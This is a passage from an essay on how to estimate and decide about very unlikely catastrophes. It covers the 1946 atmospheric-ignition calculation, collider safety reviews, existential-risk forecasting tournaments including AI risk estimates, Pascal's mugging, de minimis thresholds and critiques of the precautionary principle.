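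The reaction the three feared most turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Wherever they were unsure, they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every fusion released that much energy. They had no measurement of the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, so they used the full geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). This meant assuming that every sufficiently energetic collision would cause fusion.

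Konopinski, Marvin and Teller then divided the rate at which the air would lose energy by the rate at which it would gain it, and called the result the safety factor. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures but shrinks as the air gets hotter. It falls to "only about 1.6" just beyond 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees), according to the abstract quoted by Wiescher in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. They called the decline "disquieting".

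They were right to, because if fusion were twice as frequent as they had assumed, the safety factor would be 0.8 and the air would gain energy. But they had deliberately set the fusion rate too high. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 essay that works through the calculation, notes that the cross section probably never exceeds 1 barn, which would halve the gains and double the safety factor to 3.2.

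No bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature anyway. An alpha particle from the reaction travels about 57 metres through air, so it would escape from a smaller hot region and take its energy with it. The bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to billions of degrees. According to the essay, the Trinity bomb fell short of this by a factor of about 100 million.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed for a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They also warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, they called further work "highly desirable".

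Oak Ridge National Laboratory did some of that work in the early 1950s with an accelerator built for the purpose. Alexander Zucker, who took part in the measurements, later said that for security reasons nobody had told him directly why they mattered. The results showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

After a magazine article revived the fear in 1975, the Livermore weapons laboratory simulated the problem on computers. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulated explosion of 375 megatons, more than seven times the largest bomb ever tested. Even with the main cross section set at five times the geometric size for energetic collisions, the reactions stopped after adding less than 2.5 percent to the bomb's energy. For the sea, the staff assumed more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, the heavy form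 of hydrogen that fuses most easily, and the water added 0.006 percent. Batzel concluded that ignition was "completely impossible". His calculation is more convincing than the one from 1946 because the answer stays the same even when the assumptions are far too pessimistic.

None of these calculations gives a probability of ignition, though people often quote one. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. The 2026 essay doubts this story because the physics gives a probability of zero. It is right that the 1946 report contains no such figure. But the probability is zero only if the physics is complete and the calculation correct, and the physicists had less reason to be sure of that in 1945 than they did later. Teller wrote to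 Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

### Experiments that nature has already run

In an article first printed in March 1946, Bethe (2020) also pointed out that the centres of ordinary stars, at about 20 million degrees, are much hotter than the material around an exploding bomb, so nuclear reactions around the bomb must be less frequent than those inside stars. Batzel also used stars as evidence. They contain nitrogen and have had billions of years to burn it, yet nobody has seen signs that it fuses unusually easily. This kind of evidence does not require a complete theory of fusion, because what happens in stars already reflects any effects the theory leaves out.

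Physicists relied on the same idea when people began to worry about particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, some people feared that it would create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed that fear but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that collisions might produce strangelets. He thought a strangelet disaster was also implausible, but the press soon began asking about it.

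A strangelet is a hypothetical clump of matter containing a third kind of quark besides the two in ordinary matter. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them, and eventually the whole earth, into strange matter. A third fear was that the vacuum of space might not be in its lowest energy state. If so, a violent enough collision could start a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

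The standard reply is the *cosmic-ray argument*, which Hansson used against Roache. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space. For billions of years, some have struck the earth and the moon with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying either.

A record of trials without a catastrophe can give an upper limit on the risk. If an event has never happened in *n* equivalent trials, then with 95 percent confidence its chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. For example, if a trillion collisions of a certain kind have occurred in nature without a disaster, the chance per collision is below about 3 in a trillion. A collider that produces a million such collisions would then have a total chance of disaster below about 3 in a million, though the calculation can't show how far below.

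The moon's survival of cosmic-ray impacts is weaker evidence that colliders are safe than it first appears. When a cosmic ray hits the moon, the debris flies on at high speed and might pass through without reacting. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the debris can move slowly enough to react.

### The collider reviews

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which Brookhaven commissioned in 1999, found all three disasters "firmly excluded" by established physical laws. That same year, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz addressed the problem of fast debris in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* by considering cosmic rays that collide in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets from these collisions, and some would end up inside newly forming stars. If the strangelets were dangerous, they would destroy stars, and astronomers would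 see more explosions than they do. From the observed rate of exploding stars, the three physicists calculated a risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

Other physicists found gaps in this. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, described strangelets with hypothetical properties to which the limits would not apply. He added that the separate theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets still held. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because no one would be here to observe it if the earth had been destroyed. They corrected for this using the time at which planets form, since most observers would live on planets that had formed early if such disasters were frequent. Their limit was less than one in a trillion per year,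 lower than the earlier one.

A study group found no danger from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2003, and *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) updated that work and reached the same conclusion. By then the public worried mainly about black holes, the fear that a German citizen later took to the Constitutional Court. A simpler study, *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008), found that cosmic rays would have been far more likely than the LHC to create dangerous objects. It also conceded that a highly imaginative critic could always invent a particle, which it named "LHConium", that forms only under conditions cosmic rays never reach.

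Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano wrote the most thorough analysis of the black-hole fear in 2008, with each argument covering the case where the previous one fails. They first argued that several different physical theories imply that a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, cosmic rays would have produced stable black holes too, and any that kept an electric charge would have stopped inside the earth long ago. So only holes that quickly lost their charge could be a new danger, and current physics gives no reason to expect holes that do this without also evaporating. If such holes did exist, they would either grow too slowly to matter during the earth's natural lifetime or grow so fast that similar ones would already have destroyed the old, dense stars that astronomers can still see.

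### The chance that the argument is wrong

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but published no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a probability of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Nobody can be that sure of a conclusion that depends on a long argument, because people make mistakes in arguments much more often than once in 10⁴⁰ times.

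Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this observation into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, either the argument was sound or it was not, so

P(*X*) = P(*X* and *A*) + P(*X* and not *A*).

The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one, multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Applying this to both terms gives

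P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*).

Readers want to know P(*X*), the overall chance of catastrophe, but a safety report supplies only P(*X*|*A*), the chance of catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound.

Suppose a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 percent chance of disaster if it does. The chance that the argument is sound and disaster happens anyway is 0.999 × 0.000000001, or just under one in a billion. The chance that the argument is flawed and disaster happens is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The total is about one in 100,000, roughly 10,000 times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the total would barely change if the report had claimed 10⁻⁴⁰ instead.

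Ord and colleagues divide a safety argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and give examples of errors in each. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model omitted the contribution of one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric. The Castle Bravo error gives particular reason to doubt the ignition calculation, because both came from Los Alamos and the bomb's designers knew that the stakes were high.

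Evidence on how often such errors occur is indirect. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. The strangelet argument of Dar and his colleagues has around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent.

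These figures probably overstate the danger of trusting a physics paper, because most errors do not reverse a conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real flaw in the case for RHIC, and correcting it lowered the limit on the risk. The formula accounts for this through P(*X*|not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument fails, but people know less about this number than about any other in the formula. If the chance of a flaw is still one in a thousand, but a flawed argument carries only a one in a million chance of disaster, the total is about 2 in a billion, hardly more than the report's own figure.

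To estimate that number, a reader has to ask how likely the catastrophe would seem without the safety argument. The answer is easy for a dropped pencil because, as Ord and colleagues note, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world. It is harder for a machine like the LHC, which creates conditions no one has produced before. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a very low number for the LHC without a separate argument, and concluded that the latest safety report should not settle the question. A physicist could reply that many different things would have to be wrong at once for the LHC to be dangerous, and that this is itself an argument for a very low number.

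Ord and colleagues also answer two objections to the formula. The first is that if the argument may be wrong, the true risk could be lower as well as higher. They agree, but a stated chance of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. The second objection is that their own paper may be wrong. In their example, the corrected chance is one in a million. They calculate that a reader who is 90 percent sure the paper is wrong, but otherwise accepts the example, should still raise his estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

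The best remedy is a second argument that does not depend on the first, which is why the layers in Giddings and Mangano's analysis matter. If three independent arguments each have a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if a single mistake about gravity would undermine all three, and that mistake has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring, the chance that all three fail is at least one in 1,000. Using separate teams and separate kinds of evidence therefore reduces the risk more than making the calculations more precise.

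### Multiplying the steps

Dangers that involve people and institutions have no equation like the one for hot air. An analyst can instead list everything that would have to happen, estimate the chance of each step given the ones before it, and multiply those chances. If a catastrophe needs three steps with chances of 50, 20 and 10 percent, its overall chance is 1 percent.

This method shows where people disagree, but it is easy to misuse. Anyone can make a catastrophe look less likely by splitting the path to it into more steps and giving each a moderate chance, or by leaving out other routes to the same outcome. The steps may also depend on each other. For example, engineers who miss one fault in a system may be more likely to miss the next.

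In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used such a chain to estimate the chance of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control artificial general intelligence at about 1.6 percent. His main point was that a single figure doesn't show how uncertain the steps are. For example, a chain might have three steps, each equally likely to have a chance of 10 percent or 90 percent. Each step averages 50 percent, so the whole chain averages 12.5 percent. But only one of the eight possible combinations has 90 percent at every step, which gives a risk of about 73 percent. In the other seven, the risk is about 8 percent or less.

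Bates therefore argues that averages are misleading and that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. Even if that is true, the danger may be too large to dismiss, because expected loss depends on the average, which includes the unlikely cases where the risk is very high. A typical value is more useful to someone who can find out which case applies before having to decide.

### Asking forecasters

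The remaining method is to ask people for their judgement. In the largest attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" made forecasts between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the experts specialised in particular dangers, while the superforecasters had a record of accurate short-term predictions.

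The participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and later saw the reasoning of other teams. The organisers rewarded accuracy and persuasive explanations. Because they could not reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, they also asked participants to predict how other skilled forecasters would answer the long-term questions.

A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The table below gives the median forecasts up to 2100. The experts in the last two rows are the AI specialists.

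| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.4% | 3% |

The superforecasters and specialists had months to persuade each other and a financial reason to try, but neither group changed the other's estimates much. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction still differed by a factor of about eight. They probably disagreed about how to reason when facts are scarce, since discussion should have narrowed a gap that came mainly from one group knowing facts the other didn't. Superforecasters tend to start with how rarely such things happen, whereas specialists tend to start with the mechanism they study.

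Selection may also explain part of the gap. People who already think a danger is serious are more likely to spend their careers on it, so a panel of specialists may be more worried than the evidence warrants. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years, and that success may not carry over to forecasts about 2100.

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check short-term forecasts for 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects such as bioweapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks, according to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems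 reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3 percent chance by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent.

Since neither group did better overall, the check gives little reason to prefer either the 0.4 percent or the 3 percent estimate. The experts were less surprised by how fast AI improved, which slightly favours them. But a person can misjudge the speed of AI progress and still be right about whether capable AI would kill everyone.

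### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on figures like these. They say the practice makes speculation look legitimate through "pseudo-quantification". They accept that evidence of such a danger may come too late, but governments have to set priorities, and they don't spend much time on the chance of an alien invasion.

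Narayanan and Kapoor consider where a probability of AI catastrophe could come from. An insurer can count many similar events, but nobody has a record of civilisations that built advanced AI. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, but we have no comparable theory for predicting what societies and machines will do. The remaining source is personal judgement, and they argue that nobody can test whether a forecaster's judgement about rare events is any good.

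A forecaster's accuracy on ordinary questions can show that he is careful, but not that he can tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.01 percent chance. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance, another gives each a 0.01 percent chance, and none of the disasters happens. The first forecaster's estimates imply an 82 percent chance of this outcome, and the second's imply a 99.8 percent chance. The record therefore favours the second by only about 1.2 to 1, although their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

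*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, argues that numbers at least make people accountable. Over time, readers can see who has predicted AI progress well, which they can't do when an expert says only that a danger is "real" or "remote". This argument is good for forecasts about the next few years but weaker for forecasts of extinction, because nobody would be left to check them if extinction happened.

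A government can't avoid the question of how likely a catastrophe is by refusing to name a number. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. As with AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, only imprecise and disputed judgements. The paper argues that there is no alternative to such judgements when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options.

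Suppose a government that weighs expected losses must decide whether to allow an experiment worth $10 billion, which some scientists fear could cause an accident costing $100 trillion. If it approves the experiment, it acts as if the chance of the accident were below 1 in 10,000, and if it bans the experiment, it acts as if the chance were higher. Either decision implies a judgment about the probability, even if officials say they have no idea what it is.

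Narayanan and Kapoor hold that strict limits on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger, which is also a judgement about likelihood. But the reply shows only that everyone relies on such judgements, and a decision that implies a number is not evidence for that number. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. Their objection is therefore strong against a government that bases a ban on one group's median of 3 percent, or lifts one because another group said 0.4 percent. It is much weaker against a government that tries both figures and reaches the same decision.

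## How small a chance may be ignored

A government with two estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, such as 0.4 percent and 3 percent, still needs a rule for deciding whether to act on either one. People who agree on the chance can disagree about whether to act because they use different rules.

### Expected loss

Economists usually start from expected loss. Officials who use it as a rule choose the option with the smallest expected loss, counting the benefits given up as well as the harms.

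Suppose a technology has a one in a million chance each year of killing all eight billion people on earth. The expected loss is 8,000 deaths a year. A safeguard that halved the chance would save 4,000 expected lives a year, and a government that values each life at $10 million should be willing to pay up to $40 billion a year for it. But if the safeguard also delayed a medicine that would save 5,000 people a year, it would cause more expected deaths than it prevented, and the government should reject it.

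Supporters like this rule because it counts a death the same whether a car crash or a global catastrophe causes it. It also keeps governments from spending billions on a dramatic danger while a less dramatic one kills more people.

One objection is that 8,000 deaths a year is only an average, and no single year would have that many. The technology would kill nobody in almost every year, until the year it killed everyone. Insurers can rely on averages because they cover thousands of separate houses, and the premiums from all of them pay for the few that burn. Humanity has only one planet, so it can't spread the risk this way. This weakens the argument that the rule works out best in the long run, but it hardly shows that 8,000 is too high. If anything, losing everyone at once is worse than the same number of separate deaths, since nobody would be left to recover.

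Other critics object that the rule ignores consent. *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) describes an argument by Petrenko and McArthur that someone may play Russian roulette with his own head if he thinks it worth the risk, but not with another person's head without permission, even if the chance of killing that person is one in many millions. This explains why people resent a risk that a company imposes on them more than one they choose. It is too strict as a rule for governments, because every driver imposes a tiny risk on pedestrians who never agreed to it.

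### Pascal's mugging

The expected-loss rule has a stranger problem when there is no limit on how large a harm someone can imagine. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in 2007 and called it *Pascal's mugging*. Nick Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue between Pascal and an unarmed mugger.

Suppose a stranger demands $5 and threatens to kill a vast number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. His victim thinks the chance that he can do this is one in a trillion trillion. If the stranger threatens a million trillion trillion people, the expected loss is a million deaths, so if the victim goes by expected loss, he should pay. A more sceptical victim might put the chance a thousand times lower, but then the stranger can threaten a thousand times as many people. If avoiding a harm costs *c* and its probability is *p*, any harm larger than *c*/*p* justifies the cost. As long as *p*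 is fixed and above zero, someone can always name a harm large enough to justify paying.

The most natural reply is that *p* should fall as the threatened number of victims rises, because anyone can claim a larger number and a larger threat is less believable. If the probability falls by at least half every time the number of victims doubles, the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating. That seems sensible for muggers, though nobody has shown that probabilities always fall that fast.

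Another reply is to limit how bad any outcome can count as. If nothing counts as worse than a trillion deaths, then avoiding a one in a trillion trillion chance of any disaster is worth almost nothing. But then killing ten trillion people would count as no worse than killing one trillion, which is hard to accept.

A disaster could kill at most the eight billion people alive today. A one in a billion chance of killing them all amounts to eight expected deaths, which no government would treat as an emergency. But if we also count people who might be born later, and extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives, the same chance amounts to 100,000 expected lost lives. Whether a very small chance matters therefore depends mainly on how much we should count future people, which is an ethical question that better science can't answer.

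### Ignoring very small risks

A third reply to the mugger is to ignore him because the chance is too small. A *de minimis threshold* is a probability below which people leave a risk out of a decision. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, trace the name to a legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles, such as the theft of one cent. In the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration applied the idea to risk. It argued that many substances can in principle cause cancer, but that regulators should ignore those that are very unlikely to do so in the amounts people use. Carter and Peterson think it would be absurd to take precautions against a 1 in 19 billion lifetime risk of cancer from certain food additives.

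Regulators have good practical reasons to ignore risks below some threshold of probability, since their time is limited and almost anything people do might conceivably end in disaster. But it is hard to decide what that threshold should be.

A single threshold for all risks doesn't account for the size of the harm. A one in a million chance of a broken leg is minor, but a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths a year. Whether a risk falls below the threshold also depends on the period over which it is measured. One in a million a year is about one in 365 million a day. With a threshold of one in 100 million, an official who decides each day whether to keep running the technology would always ignore the danger, while one who decides once a year would not.

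Small risks also add up. Suppose a government ignores any technology with less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing human extinction, and over the years it approves 1,000 technologies that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.095.

The government has accepted a nearly 10 percent chance of extinction without approving anything it considered dangerous. The total chance would be much smaller if the dangers were not independent. For example, if all 1,000 depended on the same hidden fault, either all of them would happen or none would, and the total would stay at 1 in 10,000.

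The government could instead limit the total chance and divide it among the technologies. To keep the total below about 1 percent, it could allow each of the 1,000 technologies a chance of 1 in 100,000. But it would have to know in advance how many technologies people will invent.

### When the small number is itself uncertain

A different problem, raised by Carter and Peterson, is that the estimate of a small chance may itself be wrong. Suppose a scientist estimates that a substance has a one in a billion chance of giving someone cancer, but there is only a 1 percent chance that her estimate is correct. Nobody should ignore the substance because of that estimate, since the true risk could be much higher. A threshold therefore has to account for both numbers, and Carter and Peterson argue that there is no good way to do so.

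Multiplying the estimated risk by the scientist's confidence in it gives one in 100 billion. The less she trusts her estimate, the smaller the danger appears, which is backwards. Carter and Peterson therefore consider two separate thresholds. For example, regulators might ignore a risk only if it is below one in a billion and they are at least 99 percent sure of the estimate. They would then ignore a risk of 0.9 in a billion if they were 99.1 percent sure of it, but not a risk of one in a trillion if they were 98.9 percent sure. The second risk is 900 times smaller, and such a small difference in confidence should not outweigh that.

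Steglich-Petersen, in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, replies that regulators should ask how likely the substance is to be safe, because the precautionary principle usually puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the substance. Multiplying then gives a sensible result, since less confidence in the estimate means a lower chance of safety. He adds that doubt alone doesn't show that a risk is higher. For example, someone in Baltimore reads a forecast with an 80 percent chance of thunderstorms, then realises it may have been for Chicago. The true chance in Baltimore could be higher or lower than 80 percent. In a short rejoinder, also titled *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* (2016), Carter and Peterson remained sceptical that he had solved the problem.

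Both multiplications leave out the chance of harm if the estimate is wrong. The first is correct only if that chance is zero, and the second only if harm is certain, which is why it gives the substance just a 1 percent chance of being safe. The formula that Ord and his colleagues used for the collider includes the missing chance. If a wrong estimate would mean a 1 in 100,000 chance of cancer, the overall chance is 0.01 × 0.000000001 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 1 in 100,000.

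As with the collider, even a small chance that the calculation is wrong can be larger than the risk it estimates. Regulators can therefore seldom trust a calculation enough to say that a risk falls below a threshold as low as one in a billion.

### Forms of the precautionary principle

All of these calculations need a probability, and supporters of the precautionary principle want a rule for cases where nobody has a reliable estimate. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar sort the principle's many versions by strength. Weak versions permit precautions against an uncertain danger, moderate ones treat the danger as a reason to take precautions, and strong ones require them.

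The best-known wording of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference adopted in 1992. It states that a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This was worth stating because governments had waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, though critics call it trivial because no sensible rule would make people wait for full certainty. The declaration doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, and limiting the measures to cost-effective ones still requires comparing costs and benefits.

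In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread meeting. It states that people should take precautions even if they have not fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. Some critics read strong versions as requiring action whatever it costs. Project Syndicate's *Precautionary Absurdity* argues against this that asteroids, plagues, wars and many other disasters are possible, and nobody can afford to prevent them all. That objection is right about a rule that ignores cost, which Manson showed also defeats itself. It is less fair to the Wingspread version, which includes examining all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

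The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to say when strong caution makes sense. He started from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why this is a poor rule for everyday use. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Under maximin, people should choose the first option because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if each option has a 99 percent chance of its better outcome, the first is worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

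Gardiner would therefore use maximin only when four conditions hold:

- People don't know how likely the outcomes are, or have good reason to distrust the figures.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the result that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. A homeowner pays a small premium, which he will hardly miss, to avoid a loss that would ruin him. A new medicine may fail the second condition, because patients care a great deal about a cure. The last condition rules out the mugger's magic, but it also conflicts somewhat with the first, since people need at least a rough idea of an outcome's likelihood to call it realistic. Gardiner's conditions are therefore most useful when people know that a danger is realistic but can't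 say whether its chance is 1 percent or 20 percent.

Two cautious rules can also lead to opposite choices. In an example by Hansson that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, a lake seems to be dying, and a chemical might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Suppose the harm to the animals counts as a loss of 5 and the death of the lake as a loss of 12. If people use the chemical, the lake could still die, a loss of 17. If they do nothing, they lose 12 at worst, so by maximin they should do nothing. Another rule is to minimise the greatest possible regret. If they do nothing and the chemical would have worked, they lose 12 instead of 5, a regret of 7. If they use it and the lake dies anyway, they lose 17 instead of 12, a regret of only 5, so by this rule they should use it.

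The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein was one of the principle's best-known opponents. In 2005 he proposed replacing it with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, although Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar note that by 2021 he had accepted a role for it. For the worst dangers, he proposes a *catastrophic harm precautionary principle*. Under it, regulators should take a catastrophe's expected loss seriously even if its worst case is very unlikely, because people tend to neglect dangers they have never seen. They should count the wider damage a disaster sets off, such as panic and economic collapse, and they may pay extra for a margin of safety. For example, they might spend $120 million to remove a danger with an expected loss of $80 million, much as a homeowner pays more for insurance than his average loss. They must still consider what the precaution costs and what new risks it creates.

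Sunstein's version of the precautionary principle is close to expected loss with an insurance premium added. This makes it practical, but unless regulators limit how large a harm they will consider, it is vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a claimed harm is so large that it dominates the decision however unlikely it is.

### Peterson's charge of incoherence

In 2006 Martin Peterson, one of the two philosophers who raised the puzzle about uncertain estimates, argued that no precautionary rule for choosing between actions can be coherent. He stated a version so mild that he thought every supporter would have to accept it. Under this version, if two actions each carry a non-negligible chance of an equally bad catastrophe, and one is *sufficiently* more likely to cause it, people should prefer the safer one.

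Peterson then added three conditions that he considered reasonable:

- A change in the chance of a catastrophe can exactly balance some change in the chances of ordinary good outcomes.
- If one action turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people should not prefer the other.
- People can rank all their options consistently.

He proved that these conditions and the precautionary rule contradict each other, and concluded that the rule was at fault.

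Boyer-Kassem disputes the proof's assumptions, not its logic. One of his objections is that the proof requires a list of all possible outcomes, although many people want the principle mainly for cases where nobody can write one. For example, when manufacturers introduced the chemicals that later damaged the ozone layer, nobody had listed that damage as a possible outcome. He also rejects the idea that ordinary benefits can balance a catastrophe, because supporters of the principle believe that some outcomes are too bad to be offset in this way.

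Boyer-Kassem's third objection is that Peterson's rule compares only the single most likely fatal outcome of each action. He imagines a repair team choosing between two methods at a leaking nuclear plant. With invented numbers, the first method kills the team if one device explodes, which has a 10 percent chance. The second kills the team if any of eight devices explodes, each with a 4 percent chance. Peterson's rule compares 10 percent with 4 percent and favours the second method, which no cautious person would choose, because its total chance of killing the team is 32 percent if at most one device can explode. Boyer-Kassem admits that this shows only that Peterson has not proved the principle incoherent, not that the principle is coherent.

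### Stefánsson's proofs

In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) tries to repair the argument. He sets aside cases with several different fatal outcomes and replaces exact balance with the weaker assumption that *some* small increase in the chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting for a large enough ordinary benefit. He points out that most people already accept such trades. They support AI research despite warnings that it could end in catastrophe, because they expect fewer traffic deaths and better medical diagnoses.

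Stefánsson's first result concerns rules like Peterson's, which ignore small *differences* in risk. Suppose regulators treat a difference of less than 1 percentage point as too small to require caution. Plans A, B and C have catastrophe risks of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2 percent, and each plan brings much larger ordinary benefits than the one before it. The regulators prefer B to A, because the extra 0.6 points of risk are below the threshold and B has larger benefits. They prefer C to B for the same reason. But C is 1.2 points riskier than A, so the precautionary rule requires them to prefer A to C. They could switch from A to B to C and back to A indefinitely, considering each switch an improvement. This breaks *transitivity*, the condition that if C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, then C is at least as good as A.

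The second result is that rules ignoring any risk below a fixed threshold can rank plans without cycles, but break a condition Stefánsson calls *sub-alternative dominance*. This condition requires a plan to be at least as good as another if each of its parts is at least as good as the matching part of the other. Suppose the threshold is 1 percent and a farmer applies to use a chemical with a 0.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The regulator approves it, and later approves a second chemical with the same chance. Together they have a chance of about 1.2 percent, so the regulator should have refused the pair, though each was acceptable on its own.

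Stefánsson excludes cases where the individual choices affect each other. Someone may reasonably want a few drinks on any given evening but not on every evening of the year, because the harm builds up. In his proof, the conflict arises even when the chemicals don't interact. To avoid it, a regulator would have to judge all the chemicals anyone will ever submit as a group, which is impossible.

Supporters can still escape these proofs by rejecting any ordinary benefit, however large, that comes with even a slight increase in the risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson considers this too implausible to deserve serious discussion, and many supporters agree. Supporters can also say that some benefits and catastrophes can't be compared. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) shows that this doesn't always help, because versions of Peterson's contradiction remain even if people can't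 compare every pair of outcomes or probabilities.

Two hypothetical drugs illustrate part of Stewart's argument. Each has a 1 percent chance of killing a patient, but one cures 60 percent of patients and the other cures 40 percent. A rule based only on the chance of death treats them as equal, though any sensible doctor would choose the more effective drug. Stewart notes that supporters of precaution could avoid this problem by considering other factors when the chances of catastrophe are equal.

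Stefánsson's proofs apply only where people can judge some outcomes more likely than others. In those cases, he leaves readers free to keep his conditions for good choices and stop using the precautionary principle to choose between policies, or to keep the principle and give up one of the conditions. The proofs count most against fixed cut-offs, and they help to explain how a government can approve 1,000 small risks one at a time and end up with a large one. Ranking options by expected loss avoids both contradictions because each option gets a single number, but Pascal's mugger exploits this rule.

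### The bar for investigating and the bar for stopping

Many disputes about small chances become easier to settle once people recognize that they can decide a danger is worth investigating without deciding to stop the activity that might cause it.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He supports this with a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas between hospital emergency rooms and criminal courts, which both set their standard of evidence according to which mistake does more harm. Emergency rooms treat people as possible heart attack patients even though many turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack could be fatal. Criminal courts accept the opposite mistake and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person would be worse.

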